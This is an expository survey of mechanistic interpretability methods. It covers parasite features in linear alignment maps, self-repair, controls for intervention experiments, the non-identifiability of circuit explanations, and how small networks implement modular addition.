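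For example, suppose a layer has two units. The gender unit is positive for feminine subjects and negative for masculine ones, and the number unit is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. Only the number unit affects the verb. We test the false hypothesis that feminine subjects take plural verbs, using a feminine singular source, (2,−1), and a masculine singular base, (−2,−1). Both subjects are singular, so both inputs produce "is".

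We patch along the direction at 45 degrees to both axes, (1,1)/√2. The source's projection onto this direction is 1/√2 and the base's is −3/√2. Moving the base by the difference, 4/√2, adds 2 to each coordinate and gives (0,1). This moves number from −1 to +1, so the verb becomes "are", as the false hypothesis predicts. If gender is only ±1, the same patch adds 1 to each coordinate. Number then reaches only 0, on the boundary, so the verb doesn't flip, and no other angle moves number further.

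A more general linear map can still make the patch work. Suppose its coordinates are gender and (number − gender), so that the base (−1,−1) becomes (−1,0). Replacing the first coordinate with the source's value gives (1,0). This converts back to gender 1 and number 0 + 1 = 1, so the verb flips.

Sutter and colleagues prove that this works whenever the two directions are not parallel and the data are sufficiently well separated. Suppose a swap moves the activations along the steering direction by κ times the difference it measures along the discriminative direction. For inputs that differ in the feature, κ must be large enough to carry the activations across the steering boundary. For inputs that share it, κ must be small enough not to. Both are possible if

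(M + δ_steer) / (2δ_disc) < m / s,

where M is the furthest that any activations lie from zero along the steering direction, m is the smallest gap between any activations and a steering threshold, and s is the largest spread along the discriminative direction among inputs that share the feature.

The proof also works only if the network gives the algorithm's answers before any intervention, a condition the theorem doesn't state. Patching a feminine singular input with itself changes nothing, so no map can make the network produce "are" in that case.

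For rotations, the conditions are stricter. Activations must differ more along the discriminative direction, with δ_disc > M + δ_steer, and must vary little among inputs that share the feature. This is why gender has to exceed 1 in the example, where M = 1. (The printed proof subtracts one direction from the other, which pushes the output the wrong way. Adding them gives the stated result.)

### Gender, verbs and carried ones

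The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole layer, then applies an invertible linear transformation to the first two coordinates. The experiments then patched the first of these two coordinates.

Sutter and colleagues first tested the false grammar rule on Pythia-1B, with singular subjects such as "the man" and "the woman". They trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 new ones. The maps strongly shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs in many layers, while rotations had a smaller and less consistent effect. In Qwen2-1.5B, the maps multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 in the best layer, and rotations by about 8. In GPT-2 medium, the maps and rotations did about equally well, so rotations may be finding parasite features there too. A change in odds is weaker evidence than a high IIA,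 because the odds can change without changing which verb form is more probable.

The other main experiment looked for a carry variable in Llama-3.1 8B, which solves over 99% of two-digit additions. The MIB benchmark had suggested that such a model might store whether to carry a one. If it does, patching this variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64, which has one, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find the variable. The new maps appeared to find it, but three checks suggest that they found a parasite feature rather than a real variable that rotations were too restrictive to find.

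Sutter and colleagues moved the model's activations to points across the map's two-dimensional plane and recorded how the answer changed. Additions with a carry separated from those without one along one diagonal, and the answer rose or fell by 10 along the other. When they repeated this with genuine subject-verb agreement, each input already lay in the region that produces its own verb form.

They also trained maps in which the carry changes the answer by n instead of 10. For every n from 1 to 9, the maps were right at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible algorithm for addition uses a carry to add 3, so success with 10 is weak evidence that the model does what the explanation claims. This is the most persuasive check because it tests the same kind of map on a claim we know is false.

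Finally, they ablated the plane. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after ablating random planes. Addition evidently depends little on anything unique to this plane. Llama may still encode a carry variable elsewhere, perhaps non-linearly.

A similar experiment with the same model shows how easily such links arise. The researchers trained a map to make a review's subject, food or entertainment, control its predicted sentiment. On sentences with new words, the map made the intended label 37 times more probable relative to the other label.

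### When later layers compensate

The small drop after ablating the plane has another possible explanation, which is that later layers made up for the loss. The backup heads in GPT-2 small do this when the Name Movers are gone. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this self-repair from erasure, in which a later component cancels an earlier one. Suppose a component x copies an input u, a later component computes f, and the output is y = x + f. Under erasure, f is always −x. Under self-repair, f is 0 as long as x equals u, and otherwise f is u. With u = 3, the results are:

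| Experiment | y under erasure | y under self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 0 | 3 |
| Set x to 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Set x to 0 and keep f at its original value | −3 | 0 |

Setting x to 0 has no effect on y in either case. Holding f fixed shows that x contributes 3 directly in both cases, and the normal run shows whether that contribution remains in the output. An experimenter can run this test on a real network with path patching. But freezing every later component would also block the ordinary indirect effects of x, so the experimenter has to choose which components to freeze.

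Sutter and colleagues cite this work and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) when they concede that a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove the plane is unused. Comparing the plane with random planes doesn't prove this either, because self-repair could make an important plane look like a random one.

### Activations the network never normally produces

Interchange interventions insert only values that the network actually produces, but it may never produce them together. In the hand-built shape network, copying only h₁ from an input that begins (1,0) into one that begins (0,1) leaves both h₁ and h₂ at 1, a combination that no input can produce. The network's answer happens to stay the same.

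*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that such combinations are hard to avoid. Suppose a layer's normal activations fill a disc of radius r. The points (r,0) and (0,r) are on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (r,0) with the second coordinate of (0,r) gives (r,r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre. Enough patches of this kind will leave the normal region unless it is a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Grant and colleagues also found that DAS, sparse autoencoders and patches that add the average difference between two groups of inputs all produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones.

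They call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect the claim under test. For example, it may lie along directions that the next layer's weights cancel. A pernicious departure activates a hidden pathway. This pathway either produces the predicted output for the wrong reason or has an effect that would appear only in situations the experimenter hasn't tried. The distinction depends on the claim, because a departure that doesn't change the final output may still undermine a claim about an intermediate layer.

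Researchers can try to keep patched activations close to normal ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, says that resample ablation does not change the distribution of activations too much. Grant and colleagues add a penalty for unusual activations when they train an alignment map. In the earlier Alpaca experiment on prices, the penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In artificial tasks, a version that penalizes only the directions under test also made interventions work better on unfamiliar inputs. They call their method an initial step, and leave open how to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) takes up that question and notes a basic obstacle, which is that nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

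Measuring distance from normal activations also fails to detect some parasite features. In the gender example with values of ±1, the linear map turned a masculine singular state into (1,1), an ordinary feminine plural state. The network often produces that state, but not on the base input.

### Controls for an intervention experiment

Makelov and colleagues recommend patching at a bottleneck such as the residual stream. This prevents earlier components from bypassing the patch at that token, but it doesn't prevent parasite features, which Sutter and colleagues found in the residual stream. Each check below addresses a particular failure, but none can show which of two rival mechanisms is correct when both pass.

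| Control | Failure it can detect | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Run the task without intervening, and swap values between inputs that share the variable's value | The map, rather than the network, supplies the answers, or the patch pushes every input towards one answer | A parasite feature can pass |
| Test on new names, objects and templates | The map has memorised its training examples | A spurious link can generalise too |
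| Patch the whole component as well as the chosen direction | The direction works only in isolation from the rest of its component | Genuine effects within a component may cancel |
| Remove the disconnected part of the direction, rescale the rest and patch again | The difference between inputs comes from something later layers can't use | Uninformative if later layers use only one direction |
| Retrain the map on a component with random weights | The effect comes from the component's position, not from what it learned | Random weights may preserve information that a genuine mechanism also uses |
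| Train the same kind of map to link the variable to an output it should not control | The map can connect unrelated directions | Requires a link that we know to be false |
| Plot the outputs across the patched plane, with normal inputs marked | Inputs separate along one direction while another controls the output | Easy to inspect only in two dimensions |
| Ablate the direction, compare with random ones, and repeat with selected later components frozen | The network doesn't need the direction, or later layers hide its importance | Freezing can block genuine indirect effects |
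| Compare patched activations with natural ones | The patch creates an unfamiliar state | Some unfamiliar states are harmless, and some parasite features use familiar ones |

Training extra maps for these comparisons doesn't have to take much compute. On a single A40 graphics processor, Sutter and colleagues needed 2 minutes per layer for the grammar task and 95 minutes for addition.

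## Checking whether a different mechanism fits equally well

Two different explanations can both pass all of these controls. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Someone who knows only that two numbers add up to ten can't work out either number, however often they hear the total. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks, calling an explanation of a behaviour identifiable if exactly one explanation meets the chosen standards. The paper counts two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

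### Two logic circuits in one network

Their main test case is XOR, the function that outputs 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs, A and B, is 1. Several different circuits of logic gates compute it. Circuit I computes whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Circuit II computes whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1, and outputs 1 if either is true.

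One small network can implement both. Suppose its first hidden layer has the units a = A, b = B and m = ReLU(A + B − 1), and its second has p = ReLU(a − m) and q = ReLU(b − m). The output is p + q, and any positive output counts as 1.

| Input (A, B) | a, b, m | p, q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

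For Circuit I, we match "at least one" to the pair {a, b} and "both" to m. Suppose we run the base (0,1) but set m to 1, its value on the source (1,1). Then p and q are both 0, so the output is 0. Circuit I predicts the same, because "both" is now true. For any inputs, neither p nor q can be positive when m is 1, and the output is a + b when m is 0. The output is therefore positive exactly when a or b is 1 and m is 0. This is Circuit I's rule, so the circuit agrees with every interchange intervention and has an IIA of 100%. For Circuit II, we match "only A" to p and "only B" to q. The output is positive exactly when p or q is positive, so this circuit also has an IIA of 100%.

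These explanations are incompatible by the definition above, since they describe different algorithms, but they don't contradict each other. Both simplify the same longer circuit, which has a variable for each of the five hidden units. Circuit I merges a and b and leaves out the second layer, while Circuit II leaves out the first layer.

Other explanations do contradict each other, and then the choice of experiment matters. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), two hidden units each copy a single binary input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If we ablate one unit to 0, the other still gives the right answer, so each unit alone counts as a faithful circuit, and so does the pair. Preferring the smallest circuit makes this worse, because it discards the pair and leaves the two single units tied. We can distinguish the three explanations by fixing one unit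 at a time. When the input is 1, setting the first unit to 0 leaves the output at 1, but the output would be 0 if only the first unit mattered. The same test on the second unit rules out the explanation that uses only that unit, which leaves the pair.

### Counting every explanation

Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to search exhaustively, and tried the two strategies that researchers use on larger ones. In the circuit-first strategy, researchers find a part of the network that produces the behaviour and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues listed the possible subnetworks, deleted everything outside each one, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to assign a logic gate to every unit, with a boundary dividing the unit's activations into 0 and 1. In the algorithm-first strategy, researchers start with a logical formula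 and look for groups of neurons that match its intermediate variables with perfect IIA.

In a network with two hidden layers of three units, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. Only two formulas were tried on this network. Both fitted, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network, counting both.

They then trained many networks on various logic gates and changed one condition at a time:

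| Change | Circuit-first explanations | Algorithm-first explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers grow from 2 to 5 units | Median rises from 38 to 910,000 | Median rises from 8 to 3,700 |
| Network learns up to four gates at once | Fewer | Fewer |
| Training continues to a lower error | Little change after the earliest stopping point | Slightly fewer algorithms at the lowest errors |
| Training inputs contain noise | Mean rises from 107,000 to 285,000, though there are fewer circuits | No significant change |
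| Some inputs are more common in training | More | No significant change |

No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and less than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first explanation. The medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. The circuit-first figures are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network's components. Random networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations, so training isn't the cause of the multiple explanations.

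In a larger experiment, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They searched its last few layers, which had three units each before the output, and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network must have at least 3,209.

The totals overstate the number of meaningfully different interpretations, though. For another XOR network, the paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit, which use only six sets of boundaries. Interpretations with the same boundaries differ only in what a gate would output for a combination of values that no input produces. Interchange interventions can create some of those combinations, so they could rule out some of the 24 interpretations, but the circuit-first test doesn't use these interventions.

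The algorithm-first results for the same network have a similar problem. Four of 56 formulas for XOR fitted. Two of them are Circuit I, written once with an AND at the end and once with an OR and a negation. The other two compute XOR and then check again that at least one input is 1, which never changes the answer in an ordinary run.

At least one of the listed matches also seems to be wrong. Circuit I and one of the longer formulas both place "at least one input is 1" in the same neuron. Under Circuit I, swapping that neuron with base (0,0) and source (0,1) should change the output to 1. Under the longer formula, the output should stay at 0, because the first computation of XOR still gives 0. The network can't do both, so by the paper's definition the two matches can't both have a perfect IIA.

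The main finding, that several explanations pass, holds after these corrections. The listed circuit still has six readings, and it is one of 59 circuits that the search found in that network. But the evidence for any particular count is much weaker than the evidence for the main finding.

### When two explanations count as one

Researchers can try to reduce the number of rival explanations by defining when two explanations are equivalent. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, Circuits I and II are different even though one network can implement both. A different network, with the hidden units A + B and ReLU(A + B − 1), can implement Circuit I but not Circuit II, because its activations are identical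 for the inputs (0,1) and (1,0), so they can't represent "only A".

Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples, and their method doesn't require anyone to know what the interpretations are. For each of two models, they make variants by altering components that don't contribute to the behaviour. They then ask whether each model's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other model, where resemblance means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. If the two models share an interpretation, the answer should be yes about half the time for each, or once per round on average. The score, called congruity, is

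1 − |average number of yes answers per round − 1|.

It is 1 when a model's own variants are no closer than the other model, and 0 when they are always closer.

They tested this on transformers built to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the hand-written algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. With 100 variants of each, congruity was high between models with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the indirect-object task, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

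The first experiment is stronger because the right answers were known. The second created its variants by altering components outside the circuits that earlier researchers had found, so any doubt about those circuits also applies to its results. Sun and Toneva also prove that similar activations are informative only when an interpretation restricts its implementations fairly tightly. If alignment maps are unrestricted, any suitable algorithm fits any network that solves the task, so the proposed standard would treat all such algorithms as equivalent.

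Two explanations may also differ only in the coordinates they use. If a variable occupies several dimensions of a layer, one researcher's axes for that block of activations may be a rotation of another's. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* proves which changes of this kind are safe when each high-level variable has its own block and experimenters always set whole blocks. We may transform each block in any invertible way and rearrange the coordinates, provided we keep track of which ones belong together, and every explanation that held before will still hold. Any other invertible change breaks at least one possible explanation, though it may leave a particular one intact. For example, mixing two blocks can leave a variable recoverable only from both together, like "second pair same" in the odd circuit M*.

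The paper also transferred interventions between autoencoders, which are networks that compress data and reconstruct it. Of ten autoencoders trained separately from a reference model, four reconstructed the data well enough to use. Changing a block in the reference model and translating the change into these four gave nearly the intended output, with a normalised error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for reconstruction alone. The autoencoders had the same additive structure as the artificial data, which made the blocks unusually easy to find. The theorem assumes that we already have the right blocks and a correct explanation, so we can use it to show that two descriptions agree, but not to decide which is correct when they disagree.

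### How much circuits vary in practice

No one can enumerate every circuit in a language model, so researchers repeat the search under slightly different conditions and compare the circuits they find. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) did this with fast approximations to patching, on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B. It measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. When the prompts were redrawn from the same dataset with replacement, the average overlap was 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The overlap was 0.79 for new datasets of the same kind and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts.

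Changing the settings could matter more. In one of the Llama models, two searches for the circuit that picks a later year than the one in the prompt returned circuits with 10 and 28 connections. The circuits had only 3 connections in common, but their error rates were almost the same, at 0.20 and 0.19. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is at least 0.8.

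Unstable results don't prove that several explanations are valid. Méloux and colleagues point out that non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data, whereas some of this variation may come from small samples or crude approximations. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) partly supports the latter explanation. Its more careful way of scoring connections gave circuits that overlapped at least as much under resampling as the standard method's, and often more.

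It didn't remove the effect of wording. When GPT-2 small chose between singular and plural verbs, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Wu and colleagues conclude that there may be no single circuit for the whole task. In that case, each circuit may be right about its own kind of sentence, so they aren't rivals. The other study found a milder effect of paraphrasing, but it averaged over many prompts and didn't paraphrase this task, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

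Finding the same circuit repeatedly doesn't prove that it is the only one either. With the method in *Certified Circuits* (2026), circuits for recognising images overlapped by more than 0.95 across 40 random seeds, even for the least stable image classes. But a method that always picked the same one of several valid circuits would also produce high overlap. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tests for alternatives more directly by starting the search for a sufficient set of components from two different places. Both searches usually succeeded, but the two sets overlapped by only 0.31 on average. The overlap expected by chance was 0.0004, so the alternatives tend to share some components.

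*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that large transformers should contain alternative mechanisms, because they have so many subsets of connections that some very different ones must add up to nearly the same result. Small differences won't change the model's answer if the right one leads by a clear margin, which suggests that alternatives should be common when a model is confident. But *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in real language models and found more alternatives when the model was unsure. The first paper's theorem shows that alternatives exist somewhere in the whole network, so it doesn't necessarily predict how many a small group of neurons contains.

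### One behaviour, many arrangements

In the philosophy of mind, multiple realisation is the idea that creatures with very different nervous systems can have the same mental state, such as pain. Neural networks may likewise perform the same task through different mechanisms. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that all determined without error whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones. The smallest set of units that carried the relevant variable contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

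This is a problem for anyone who hopes to predict and control a system by understanding its parts. If a behaviour doesn't depend on any particular arrangement of parts, knowing the present arrangement may be of little use after further training or an intervention that triggers self-repair. In the same study, the smallest set in one language model grew from two components to three and then returned to two during the second half of training, while accuracy held steady. But the set's size depends on a threshold, so a slight shift in the network can change the count without a new mechanism appearing.

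Multiple realisation across networks limits how far a finding generalises, but it bears on identifiability only if a single network contains several arrangements that can each perform the task. Thirty networks with thirty different mechanisms could each have exactly one correct explanation. The differences between networks may also be smaller than they look. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that small transformers trained from different seeds learn the same features up to a rotation. In *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), searches with three seeds agreed on 17 of the 18 routes they kept.

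Some researchers reply that having several explanations is harmless if they all predict the same things. In their enumeration study, Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously and compare it to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but predict identical observations. For researchers who want a single explanation, they suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal reason for every component an explanation leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest candidate would be enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation because it has one extra node.

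How good the reply is depends on which predictions have to agree. All explanations that pass a circuit-first search predict the same outputs on ordinary inputs, because the search tests for this. If two units copy the same input, the explanations "the first unit does it" and "the second unit does it" agree until one unit fails, then make opposite predictions. Circuits I and II never conflict, but only Circuit I predicts what happens if the unit m breaks. Someone who wants to repair or control a network needs explanations that agree about interventions as well as outputs.

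The evidence from language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for a fixed task in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found circuits with different components that were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits that came from different but defensible choices of analysis, and found that they weren't interchangeable. Both results can be true, since the first paper varied the inputs and the second varied the analysis. A researcher who relies on the reply therefore has to test whether the rival circuits in their case behave alike, as opponents of a proposed mechanism have had to do for networks trained on group operations.

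## Networks trained on arithmetic with known algebra

Modular addition, a group operation, is the task that researchers have explained most fully. It works like addition on a clock face with p hours instead of twelve. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and must give the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Researchers can list every input, and they know the algebra well enough to guess what a mechanism might look like before examining the network.

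### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer does this for p = 113. Take a whole number k, called a frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The mechanism has three steps:

1. Turn a into the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), and b into the pair cos(wb), sin(wb). Each pair is a point on a circle.
2. Combine the pairs to get the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b:
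cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give each possible answer c the score
cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

The wrap-around needs no separate step, because adding p to a + b only adds k full turns. The score reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. Only step 2 has to multiply quantities that both depend on the input. In step 3, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c, so the network can store them in its output weights.

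Suppose p = 5, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 4. The angles for a and b are 216° and 288°, which add up to 504°, or 144° after removing a full turn. The possible answers are 72° apart, so 144° is the angle for 2, which is the remainder when 3 + 4 is divided by 5.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

With p = 113 and a single frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answers score cos(2π/113), which is only about 0.0015 less than the right answer's score of 1, so a tiny error could change the answer. The gap is the same for every frequency, but the wrong answers with the highest scores differ. For k = 14, they are 8 away from the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of 113. For k = 35, they are 42 away. Adding the scores for several frequencies therefore helps, since a wrong answer that scores high on one usually scores low on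 another. The trained network relied on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores about 2.6.

### Evidence from weights, ablations and training

Nanda and colleagues trained the transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

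They looked for circles in the finished network with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The network's embedding (the list of numbers it assigns to each input) had six frequencies of appreciable size out of a possible 56, and later layers made significant use of only five. The weights from the MLP's 512 neurons to the 113 answers could have needed 113 independent directions, but ten, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced them with an error of less than 0.55%. Along these directions, multiples of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in the MLP's activations. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the final scores.

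A close fit could still miss a small but important detail, so Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, the penalty that training is designed to reduce.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with formulas that each use one frequency | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the final scores with the sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
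| Keep only the ten directions of the MLP's activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Assigning equal probability to each of the 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than chance. Two of the simplifications lowered the loss, presumably because they removed noise that isn't part of the explanation.

They also used the explanation to follow the network through training. Restricted loss measures the network's error when only the five frequencies are kept in its scores, and excluded loss measures its error on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary losses hardly changed, so the rotation mechanism was already forming well before accuracy jumped.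 The jump came between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, when weight decay (a training rule that shrinks weights) removed the memorised solution. Both measures use frequencies taken from the finished network, so they can't predict when grokking will happen.

None of these tests checks interventions against the predictions of a small causal model. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) comes closer. It rewrites the explanation as separate components with defined inputs and outputs, and states axioms that the components should satisfy. It has to round the components' continuous outputs to discrete values before the axioms apply.

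### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this mechanism the Clock and reported that very similar networks use a different one. They set p = 59 and compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with a version whose attention is constant. In their account, the Clock uses attention to do the multiplication in step 2, which constant attention can't do.

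The second mechanism, the Pizza, averages the two points on the circle instead. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

It lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose angle is half the one we want. It may be on either side of the centre, because the first factor can be negative. Taking absolute values removes this ambiguity. It also doubles the angle, since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. The score for answer c becomes

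|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor makes the Pizza unreliable when a and b are nearly opposite each other. On a twelve-hour clock with k = 1, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre of the circle, although the sums differ. Networks avoid this problem by using several frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network's embedding, it answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

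The Pizza's formula fits that network well. With a single circle in place, it explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock's formula. The right answer's score also depended strongly on a − b in this network and much less in the ordinary one. When the strength of attention was varied gradually, networks switched fairly sharply from one pattern to the other, and wider networks switched only at stronger attention.

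Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task, and between 6% and 12% of deeper ones, passed the test for circular embeddings. Zhong and colleagues left the others, whose embeddings formed lines or looping Lissajous-like curves, for later study. These networks may be more similar to the described ones than they look, because a Lissajous curve comes from plotting waves of different frequencies against each other, and any component that mixes frequencies scores low on the test.

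We can see how ReLU neurons produce the Pizza's score by following one frequency. Suppose the input to a neuron, before ReLU, is

cos(wa − φ) + cos(wb − φ) = 2cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 − φ),

where φ is a constant, the neuron's phase. Suppose also that its weight to answer c is proportional to cos(wc − 2φ). If there are many neurons with evenly spread phases, their total contribution approximates an integral over φ, and this integral is proportional to the Pizza's score. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains the MLP along these lines, as a device for numerical integration. Earlier work had described what the MLP computes but not how it does so.

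### Looking for one account of both

The form of these neurons suggests that the Clock and the Pizza may not be separate mechanisms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that if each neuron's phase is the same for a and b, the inputs to all neurons of one frequency depend on only two numbers, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, so the points they define fill a disc. If the two phases are unrelated, the neurons' inputs depend on four numbers and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Under these assumptions, the points never form the single circle that the Clock requires.

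Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks of each of four types and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most. In both kinds of transformer, these pairs clustered where a and b are equal, as they should if the phases match. The distributions for the two transformers differed by about 0.02 on a standard measure, while the distribution for a simple network that adds the embeddings differed from theirs by about 0.10 and 0.12. They also examined a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance within a frequency, and the points also filled a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

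This is strong evidence against the claim that attention outputs a finished angle for a + b. It weakens Nanda and colleagues' explanation much less, because they found cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) in the MLP's activations after ReLU, and a disc before ReLU is compatible with that. Their three steps still describe the calculation, but where and how the second step happens needs correcting.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed a more abstract account based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us find a number from its remainders. For example, the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder narrows the candidates to an evenly spaced set, called a coset, and the answer is the number that all the sets share.

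A neuron can do something similar. If p is 66, a wave in a with frequency 11 repeats every six steps, so it depends only on the remainder of a divided by 6. If p is 67, which is prime, no frequency gives such an exact repeat. The neuron then responds to numbers that are close together after the circle is reordered, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. On their account, each frequency supports a range of answers, and the network outputs the one where the ranges overlap.

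The account makes a testable prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose we choose m frequencies at random and give them equal weight. McCracken and colleagues prove that, with probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every other by more than δm if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For p = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, four frequencies are enough. If p is a hundred times larger, eight are enough. In experiments, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of p, for both kinds of transformer and for plain MLPs. Replacing neurons with idealised waves preserved perfect accuracy over a wide range of training settings. For p = 66, all the architectures tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets.

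A network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding is an exception and learns every available frequency. With either a trainable embedding or more layers, it learns only a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

Their account fits both the Clock and the Pizza partly because it includes little detail about intermediate steps. Both mechanisms add up waves that peak at the right answer, so a coarse enough model describes both. The account is useful for explaining why a few frequencies are enough, but a more detailed one is needed to explain what a particular layer computes. The remainder theorem serves as an analogy when p is prime, because a prime modulus can't be split into smaller factors.

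Researchers agree more widely about the circles themselves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies of modular addition that found them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same waves and trigonometric identities in a diffusion model (a network that generates images) when the numbers to be added are shown as pictures.

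### From clocks to shuffles

The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group called S₅, just as the shifts of a clock's hands form a group. The order of two clock shifts never affects the result, but the order of two rearrangements can, so combining rearrangements is a harder version of modular addition for a network.

Mathematicians study groups through representations, which assign each member a matrix (a grid of numbers that transforms vectors) so that multiplying matrices matches carrying out the operations in succession. For the clock, the matrix for a is a rotation by the angle wa. One representation of S₅ uses five-by-five matrices that rearrange five coordinates. These all leave the vector (1,1,1,1,1) unchanged, and setting that direction aside leaves the four-dimensional standard representation. It is irreducible, meaning it cannot be split any further. An even simpler irreducible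 representation, the sign representation, assigns +1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest.

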